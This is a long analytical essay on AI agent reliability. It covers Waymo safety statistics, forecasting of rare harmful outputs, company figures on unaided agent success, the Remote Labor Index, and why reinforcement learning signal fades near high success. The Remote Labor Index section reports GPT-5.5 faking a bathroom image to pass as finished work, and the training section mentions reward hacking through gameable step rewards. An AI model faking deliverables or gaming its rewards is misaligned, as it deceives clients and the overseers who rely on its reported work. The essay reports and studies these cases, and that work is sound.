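Developers of driverless cars faced the same problem a decade ago. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how many miles of test driving would show that the cars were safe. They used human drivers as the benchmark, with 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The last column of the table applies their formulas to an agent, with a person who gets one task in 100 wrong as the benchmark.

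| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Agent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 299 tasks |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 9,600 tasks |
| Rate below the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 12,400 tasks |

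All the figures are for 95% confidence, and those in the last row also give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The figures in the second row are much larger than those in the first because an estimate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 observed failures. Showing a smaller improvement takes even more testing, such as 215 billion miles if the cars caused only 5% fewer deaths than human drivers.

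A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release. They recommended adding simulations, pilot schemes, and regulations that adapt as evidence comes in.

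Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. A difference this large is much easier to establish than a 20% improvement.

There is less evidence on more severe crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, based on about three crashes when 58 would be expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For deaths, the company says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in the table, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 32 times that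 many miles.

The human error rate depends on what people count. Kalra and Paddock's 77 injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million, is about a fifth of Waymo's human benchmark. They counted injured people across the whole country, while Waymo counts vehicles in injury crashes, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the national 0.77 would wrongly suggest that its cars were barely safer than people.

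The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, reached a similar result with its own method. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police. Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. This result also depended on a grader's judgment, because for the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, researchers read the crash reports and decided whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

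These comparisons show that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that driverless cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. An 82% reduction is less than one order of magnitude, or about three quarters of a nine. Waymo points to a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. The model's alternative is human driving, as in the bookkeeper formula. That seems the right test for the total number of injuries, but it doesn't determine how much risk passengers and regulators will accept from a machine.

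### The freeway pause

Waymo's published comparison does not yet cover freeway trips, which the company began offering in California in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

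It was Waymo's second pause that year, after it stopped freeway rides in May. In June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. It brought the rides back gradually from late July, but the regulator said cars kept entering construction zones despite the corrections, as Sataua reported. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

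Even a perfect count of crashes would have missed these failures, because nobody crashed. The safety record from city streets was also weak evidence about freeway work zones, much as repeated success on 100 tasks is weak evidence about the next one. The three cars on Route 101 probably didn't fail independently, because cars with the same software can all misread the same closure, whereas human drivers' mistakes are more varied. Similarly, if thousands of firms use the same agent, one misunderstanding of a new tax form could spoil all their accounts in the same week.

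Software updates also make reliability harder to establish. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because each version alone has too few. Reimer warned that today's cars may behave differently from those that drove many of those miles. Strictly, the count should start again after every update. Developers replace their agents' models every few months, so by the time a customer has collected 2,995 attempts without a failure, the model they tested may have been replaced.

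### Estimating failures too rare to see

A developer can recreate rare situations instead of waiting for them. Waymo simulated past fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. Such tests help developers find and fix faults, but they include only situations someone has thought to recreate. They also don't give an overall failure rate unless the developer knows how often each situation arises.

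Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies harmful answers that might appear only after a model has received a very large number of prompts. A prompt that looks safe in one trial may produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 repeats, so the Anthropic-led team estimated the probability of a harmful answer for every prompt in a small test, instead of just recording whether a single answer was harmful. The team then used these estimates to predict how high the probability would be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

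They took the ten highest probabilities and calculated −log(−log p) for each. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the forecast extends that line. If the worst prompt's probability is written as 10^(−x), each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies x by the same fraction. For example, if x is 3 for the worst prompt in 100 and 2 for the worst in 1,000, the fraction is two thirds.

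| Number of prompts | x | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high because it makes a model seem safer than it is.

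The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails if users change what they ask for or attackers adapt. It also assumes that the highest scores follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual prompts can change its slope. The experiments tested forecasts for sets at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, so forecasts for billions of prompts would go well beyond the range tested.

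A developer could apply the same idea to agents by estimating the failure rate on each task and forecasting the worst, but this would take a lot of testing. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a fixed answer directly from the model, without repeated sampling. That isn't possible for a long task with many acceptable results, so the developer would have to run each task repeatedly. Measuring a 1% failure rate takes hundreds of attempts, so testing 1,000 tasks would take hundreds of thousands, far more than the 2,995 that can establish a 99.9% average success rate. But the developer would learn how unreliable the agent is on its worst tasks, which an average doesn't show.

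The forecast also depends on finding tasks that the agent occasionally fails. If it succeeds every time on 1,000 test tasks but always fails on some rare kind that the test left out, the test provides no occasional failures to extrapolate from.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory in a similar way to forecast the chance that at least one of n new prompts will exceed a chosen level of risk. If a share q of prompts exceeds that level, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 exceeds it, the chance over 10,000 new prompts is 63%. The researchers had 7,725 prompts and used 30% to make their forecasts and 70% to check them, so they extrapolated to a set only a little over twice as large as the one they forecast from. The prompts were also 25 paraphrases each of 309 questions, so the number of independent questions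 was much closer to 309 than to 7,725.

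## How often agents finish real assignments without human help

A reliability test needs thousands of attempts, which are expensive to stage, but companies whose staff use agents all day produce that many through ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures from this use. The figures cover tasks that somebody needed done, an advantage over most benchmarks. But employees choose which tasks to give the agents, and they step in when something goes wrong.

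### What a correction hides

Suppose the shop owner sits beside the agent for 20 monthly reconciliations, and 18 of them end up correct. In ten of those 18, the owner made an intervention, which is a correction or instruction that a person gives after the task has begun, such as pointing out that the hotel bill was in euros. So 90% of the reconciliations were correct, but only eight of the 20, or 40%, were correct without help.

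Without the owner's corrections, the agent would have got between eight and 18 months right. Some corrections prevented a failure, while others fixed errors the agent was about to catch itself. The unaided success rate is therefore a cautious estimate of how the agent would do alone, and the overall rate is a generous one.

Let u be the chance that the agent would succeed if left alone, and g the share of would-be failures that a person rescues. The overall success rate is then

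u + (1 − u)g

If an attentive user rescues 90% of failures, an agent that would fail half its tasks alone succeeds on 95% of them, and an agent that would fail a tenth succeeds on 99%. The user's help shrinks the gap between the two agents from 40 percentage points to 4. If the first user stops watching, the same agent's success rate drops from 95% to 50%.

A simple count of interventions treats different kinds of intervention as equal. A shop owner may change the request halfway through, which is not the agent's fault. The agent may also stop to ask whether the shop has a second bank account, and the owner can answer when convenient. A correction that the agent didn't ask for is a greater burden, because somebody has to be watching the agent to make it. Evaluators who count answers and corrections equally will penalise an agent for asking questions when it should.

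### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of building an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

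OpenAI also reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention. This is consistent with the announcement, because the definition of the intern requires human direction, and human interns need correcting too. But it means the announcement is about what an agent and a supervisor can do together. The supervisor's share of the work probably grows with the complexity of the task, since OpenAI found that agents needed more steering on more complex tasks.

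In November, OpenAI published a second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents succeed without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March | Unaided success, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

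The overall success rate, which includes successes with human intervention, must be higher than the 35% unaided rate. If more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, the overall rate would be above 70%. OpenAI changed its method between the two accounts, so this is only a rough guide to how large the gap can be.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). The other 75% includes every task that an agent completed after a researcher corrected it, and for long tasks these could be a large share. TechRadar therefore misread the results when it wrote, in its summary of Udinmwen's article (2026),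 that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks".

Still, the unaided figures are the relevant ones for someone who wants to hand over a task and leave, and none of them reaches 90%. Even in monitoring, agents needed help or failed about one time in five. A single benchmark score would also hide the spread from 79% to 25%, which occurred within one company, among people who know these agents as well as anyone does.

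### How OpenAI decides that a task succeeded

An AI agent, rather than a person, classified these sessions for the September figures, and OpenAI counted only those whose outcome it could establish. In its graph of success rates over time, OpenAI also dropped any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can distort the success rate in either direction. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The reported rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Sessions may be uncertain because the researcher accepted a good result and moved on without comment, or because the task was a matter of judgement, where agents tend to be weaker. In interviews for the November account, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according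 to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

The time bands are estimates as well. In *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a study of people who use its coding agent Codex, OpenAI had a model estimate from session transcripts how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI called the results "directional rather than exact". If it estimated its researchers' tasks in the same way, the model may have put failed tasks in a longer band than identical tasks that went smoothly, because a transcript full of failed attempts makes a task look hard. Success would then seem to fall more steeply with task length than it really does.

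### What people choose to hand over

OpenAI cautioned that the tasks its researchers assign to agents may have changed between March and October. Such a change can raise or lower the success rate whether or not the agents improve. Suppose researchers have two kinds of three-hour task, routine and unfamiliar, and at first delegate equal numbers of each.

| | Success on routine tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Routine share | Overall success |
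|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Same agent, safer assignments | 80% | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| Better agent, harder assignments | 90% | 40% | 10% | 45% |

In the second row, the success rate rises by 18 points because the researchers have learned what the agent is good at, though the agent itself hasn't changed. In the third, the agent has improved at both kinds of work, but its success rate falls because the researchers trust it with harder tasks. Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve the problem, because all of these tasks take three hours.

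OpenAI has reported signs of both shifts. In September it said that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. It also reported notable growth in the use of agents to monitor runs, which is what they do best, and this would raise the rate. But a change in the mix of categories is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If agents had always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of everything else, monitoring would have had to grow from zero to 39% of all tasks to raise the average from 25% to 46%. Researchers could also have become more selective within each category, and no published figure rules that out.

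The unaided success rate also depends, less obviously, on how closely people supervise the agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher, and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents at once. Nobody can follow five agents as closely as one. When researchers intervene less, some sessions that would have been aided successes become unaided successes, and others become failures. For a given agent and set of tasks, less supervision can therefore raise the unaided rate but not lower it. In the shop owner's case, the rate is 40%, and it would be somewhere between 40% and 90% if the owner stopped interfering. Part of OpenAI's improvement may come from researchers being too busy to correct their agents.

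The improvement is still slower than METR's measurements would suggest. By Ord's half-life formula, the rise in each band means that the half-life not quite doubled in seven months. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would nearly quadruple in that period. Harder assignments could explain the difference, or agents may be improving more slowly at a real company's work than at self-contained tasks.

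To separate an agent's ability from people's choices about which tasks to give it, an experimenter has to fix the task and randomly assign each person an agent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Participants couldn't give the better model easier work, so selection can't explain the gap. But the experiment measured how quickly a person and an agent work together. A study of how reliably agents work without human help would need the same random assignment, with each agent working alone.

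### Google's 88%

Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that by Google DeepMind's own published figure, about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The remaining 12% isn't necessarily the share of work that Google's agents do alone, so it may not be comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

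OpenAI counts how many of the tasks researchers gave to agents were completed unaided, while Google DeepMind counts how many code changes involved a person. A change can involve a person because the agent failed, because the developer preferred to write part of it, or because nobody gave it to an agent. Suppose developers give agents 20 of every 100 changes to do alone, and the agents complete 12. The agents' unaided success rate is 60%, but people were involved in 88% of the changes.

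"Steer" also covers more than intervening. A developer who sets out the design before the agent starts has arguably steered the change without correcting anything. The 88% also isn't broken down by task length, so a one-line fix may count as much as a week's work.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how often agents finish work without human help. Google has said that AI generates 75% of its new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024. If a developer explains a change, rejects two drafts and accepts the third, AI has written all the code, but with a good deal of human help.

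Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led", which The Rundown AI reports was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so work can count even if a person corrected Claude along the way, whereas OpenAI's unaided rate excludes such work. Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Each company's figure can show a trend within that company if its method stays the same, but the figures are not a sound basis for ranking the three companies.

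### Whole projects for a paying client

The Remote Labor Index tests agents without any human help. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

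An agent gets the client's brief and files, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The Center uses this standard to judge whether a client would accept the work.

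The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These are 38, 20 and 15 of the 240 projects, so the order of the last two could be due to chance. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. Stronger models have come out since and may well do better.

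The standard is strict in that a client might accept work slightly worse than the professional's, and would usually ask for revisions before rejecting it. A second professional given the same brief would not always match the first either, and it would help to know how often. Still, five in six of Fable 5's projects fell short, and the Center says that none of the three projects it shows as examples would pass as finished work. In one, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring around a new stone. The result looks far better than older models' attempts, but a close look at the prongs shows flaws.

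The automation rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer, whereas OpenAI's rates fall. Agents finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or playtest a game, which a professional does quickly. The length of a freelance job is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent can do it.

The index also shows how far a model can be trusted to grade agents' work. The Center built an automated judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined rate of 3.3%. On newer models the judge accepted far too many projects, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. Human evaluators must have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 ones. In one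 project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. To catch this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model and see that it looked nothing like the picture.

By the grader formula, the judge accepted at most about 3% of the older models' bad work but at least 11% of the newer models'. OpenAI's session figures also rely on a model's verdicts, so wrongly accepted work could have inflated them too. Its classifier probably has an easier job, because code can be run and OpenAI leaves out the unclear cases. If the classifier's false-acceptance rate had risen from 3% in March to 12% in October, and it never rejected good work, the true unaided rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would have risen from 21% to 39%, instead of the reported 23% to 46%. That would still be a gain of 18 percentage points, compared with the reported 23.

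Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the index's freelance projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could take over a profession. Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tested agents on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the agent has to gather the context itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. The score is roughly the share of the grading criteria that an agent met, so it gives credit for unfinished work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

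## Why the training signal fades as success rises

OpenAI's agents failed or needed help about one time in five, even on the kind of work they did best. Developers try to improve reliability mainly with reinforcement learning, which works by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. As failures become rare, these comparisons provide less training signal.

### One round of training

Suppose a developer wants the shop owner's agent to reconcile accounts more reliably. The agent makes eight attempts at the same month's accounts, and the grader gives each an outcome reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Six succeed, so the average reward is 0.75. The training program subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.25 for each success and −0.75 for each failure. It then changes the model's weights slightly to make actions in the successful attempts more likely and actions in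 the failed ones less likely. The next round starts from the updated weights, usually with other tasks.

The formula behind this update is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and J(θ) for its average reward. ∇J(θ) is the change in the weights that raises this average fastest. E is an average over attempts, τ is one attempt, and R(τ) is its reward. At step t, hₜ is everything the agent has seen so far, aₜ is the action it takes, and π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability of that action. Each term ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) is a change in the weights that would make the action more likely, and the reward scales that change. In a language model, the smallest actions are single tokens.

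Subtracting a fixed baseline from R(τ) leaves the average direction of the update unchanged but makes it much less noisy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i, which replaces R(τ) in the formula, is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In the example σ is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. Some versions, such as Dr. GRPO, leave out the division by σ. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a further penalty can keep the model close to a frozen reference copy, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) sets out.

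### When nearly every attempt succeeds

If all eight attempts succeed, each reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all eight fail. For an agent with success rate p, the chance that a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

This is highest when p is 50%, which is one of several reasons *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats 50% as the most informative success rate for training.

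| Success rate | Groups of eight with both results | Attempts per usable group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |

The same effect appears in the formula for the average update. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a study from Meta, write the gradient of a task's success rate as

∇p = p(1 − p)(g_S − g_F)

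where g_S is the average change in the weights that makes the successful attempts more likely, and g_F is the same for the failed ones. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a 50% success rate, about 0.01 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%.

In a simple model of this effect, training can adjust only one number for a task, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). Near 100% success, each update lowers the failure rate by an amount proportional to the square of that rate, so after t updates the failure rate is roughly proportional to 1/t. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore takes about ten times as many updates as going from 90% to 99%. Karpathy expected each step in the march of nines to take the same amount of work, but he was describing a whole engineering effort, in which people can change the method. Dividing by σ makes a lone failure in a group of eight count about three times as much, but it helps only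 when a failure occurs.

In real training, unlike in this model, tasks share the same weights, so failures on a nearly mastered task can disappear while the agent trains on other tasks. When Decugis and colleagues trained a model on software repair, its success rate rose from 44% to 74% on the training tasks and from 44% to 77% on SWE-bench Verified tasks that it had never practised. But both gains started at 44%, so we can't tell from them whether transfer also removes the last 1% of failures.

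The remaining failures are also more likely to be grading errors. At a 99% success rate, most of them may be good results that the grader wrongly rejected, and training would discourage those results.

### What the remedies cost

One way to restore the signal is to give the agent harder tasks, on which it succeeds about half the time. This builds new skills, but it fixes the remaining failures on the old tasks only if those skills transfer. Harder tasks also cost more to collect, and they can be too hard. On the difficult mathematics problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems within 16 attempts, so most of them gave it little or no signal. *Max Out GRPO Signal* addresses this by starting the model partway through a known solution and adjusting how much of the solution it gets.

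Partial credit can also help with tasks that are too hard, because eight failed attempts can then get different scores. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a coding agent's reward is the share of the requested behaviour that works, or zero if it breaks any existing feature. This does nothing for an agent that is close to 100% success, because eight perfect attempts still all score 1.

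Many developers discard uniform groups and run more tasks until they have a full batch. Without this filtering, each update has fewer useful groups as the agent improves, and the updates get noisier. But the developer has already paid for the discarded attempts, as *Orchard* (2026) points out, and an attempt at a software task can be long and expensive. In the Baidu experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the models solved far fewer than half of the test problems, and ordinary training on software repair kept only about 26 to 31 of the 64 groups in a batch. At a 99% success rate, about five of the 64 would remain.

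Larger groups are more likely to contain a failure. At a 99% success rate, a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing one, and a group of 459 has a 99% chance. But the agent still fails once per 100 attempts on average, however the developer groups them. Developers can use attempts more efficiently by moving them between tasks. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) proposes giving fewer attempts to easy questions and more to hard ones, and Orchard keeps running attempts at a task until it can assemble a balanced group.

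Of these remedies, only replaying failures makes failures more common on a task the agent has nearly mastered. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) began with 2,147 mathematics questions that a small model answered correctly in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each question, they cut off one wrong answer at a point from which the model still reached the right answer about half the time, then trained the model to continue from there.

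| Training | Average score on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Ordinary, on the same questions | 40.7% |
| Ordinary, on as many new questions of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
| From the start of a wrong answer | 44.5% |

Training on those 2,147 questions therefore still helped as much as training on a new set. Finding the wrong answers took 128 attempts at each of 7,500 questions, or 960,000 in all, and the researchers then tested nine cut-off points for each wrong answer. Simply cutting every answer in half worked almost as well (44.3%). The gains eventually levelled off, and the researchers had to collect new failures from the updated model to improve it further. The trained model was also slightly more likely to abandon reasoning that had started correctly.

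Zhu and colleagues at Baidu use a program that replays the start of a failed attempt when six or seven of eight attempts succeed, and the start of a successful one when only one or two succeed. For an agent with tools, the program has to rerun the old actions to rebuild the files and other conditions. With this method, the smaller of their two software models had 37 usable groups per batch instead of 26, reached the ordinary method's best score in half the time, and eventually solved 29.5% of SWE-bench Verified instead of 27.4%. But the program discards any group in which all eight attempts succeed, which is 92% of groups at a 99% success rate.

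Both methods train only what the model does after the replayed part, so neither makes the original mistake less likely. They teach an agent to recover from a wrong match in a spreadsheet, but an agent can't undo sending a bank statement to the wrong person.

### Which action deserves the credit

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose seven of eight reconciliations succeed, and the eighth fails because the agent matched the hotel bill to the wrong payment. Before any division by σ, that match gets an advantage of −7/8, and so do the 39 correct matches in the same attempt. If all eight attempts open the bank statement first, that action gets +1/8 seven times and −7/8 once, which adds up to zero. A harmless choice that only the failed attempt made, such as sorting the receipts by date, gets only the −7/8, so training discourages it as strongly as the mistake.

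These accidents average out over many groups, but long tasks contain a great many of them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this credit assignment problem, cites a software-repair experiment in which the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action in a 100-turn task is roughly 100 times lower than for a single answer.

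One solution is to reward individual steps, which works well if the value of each step is known exactly. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which a program can calculate the value of every move. Exact step rewards kept the agent's performance steady even when it had few turns. So did GiGPO, a 2025 method that compares what happened after different attempts reached the same situation. But on a function-calling benchmark with no exact step values, GiGPO did no better than GRPO when the agent had few turns.

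Most real work is like the second case, and an imperfect step reward encourages reward hacking. According to Zhang's account of PURE, a 2025 method, a model rewarded with the sum of its step scores can collect points for steps that look safe but don't help solve the problem. PURE instead values a position by the lowest step score still to come. SPRO, another 2025 method, removes a step and measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes. Its developers reported that training was 3.4 times as efficient as with GRPO, though on reasoning problems rather than agent tasks.

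A second model, called a critic, can instead learn to estimate the chance of success from any point in an attempt. If V(h) is this estimate after history h, the simplest measure of credit for an action is the change it causes:

credit = V(after the action) − V(before it)

If the wrong match lowers the critic's estimate from 0.95 to 0.40, that step is scored −0.55, and a later correction earns credit for recovering most of the drop. A good critic can therefore reveal mistakes inside successful attempts, even in a group where all eight succeed. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older method that GRPO simplified, uses a critic this way, usually combining the changes in its estimate over several steps.

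Some developers of agents for long tasks have gone back to using critics. *T1* (2026) first used GRPO to train an agent that works in a computer's command line. The agent solved 46 of 89 test tasks after ten training steps and still 46 after 20, and the training reward fluctuated without a trend, so *T1* switched to PPO with a full-size critic. Twenty steps is a short trial, and GRPO might have improved later. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also uses PPO to train its coding agent. Its critic receives test results that are hidden from the agent, which makes the critic's estimates more accurate. Training can then penalise a single bad tool call without penalising the rest of the attempt.

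A critic takes a lot of computing power to train, and its errors carry over into the agent's training. It may also be unnecessary for a developer who can run enough attempts. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that critic-free GRPO narrowed its gap with PPO as batches grew, on two simulated control tasks.

The most direct approach is to branch: return to a point in the attempt, run it forward several times and count the successes. VinePPO, published in 2025, did this with mathematics problems and beat PPO with a learned critic. Branching takes a lot of computation for an agent. Running eight continuations from each of 64 turns means 512 partial runs, or about as much work as 256 full attempts, to assign credit within a single attempt. Eight continuations are also far too few for a reliable agent. A developer needs about 140 continuations of each action to tell one that leaves a 95%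 chance of success from one that leaves 99%. The developer also has to restore files and accounts to exactly how they were at the branching point, because giving the model the earlier text again doesn't undo actions such as payments.

Newer methods therefore branch only where it seems worthwhile. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model judge to pick the part of an attempt that probably decided the result, then assigns credit based on new continuations from that point. *BranPO* (2026) sets the number of branches according to how often the agent succeeds at the task.

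Outcome rewards can also improve how a model recovers from mistakes more than how it acts in general, a difference the success rate doesn't show. Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences put models from before and after GRPO training in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake. Immediately after a mistake inserted by the researchers, it was better in 67.3% and 65.7%. From there, the trained model went on to succeed in 38.5% of programming attempts, compared with 22.9% for the model from before GRPO training.

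In the earlier formula for long tasks, (1 − e(1 − r))^n, this training raised the share of errors repaired, r, but did not lower the error rate per step, e. Repairing more errors is enough for work that an agent can check and redo, but the unchanged error rate is worrying for payments and deletions, where the first action has to be right. The models were small, mostly about four billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

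### New abilities or steadier ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more consistently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt (pass@1), but the untrained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

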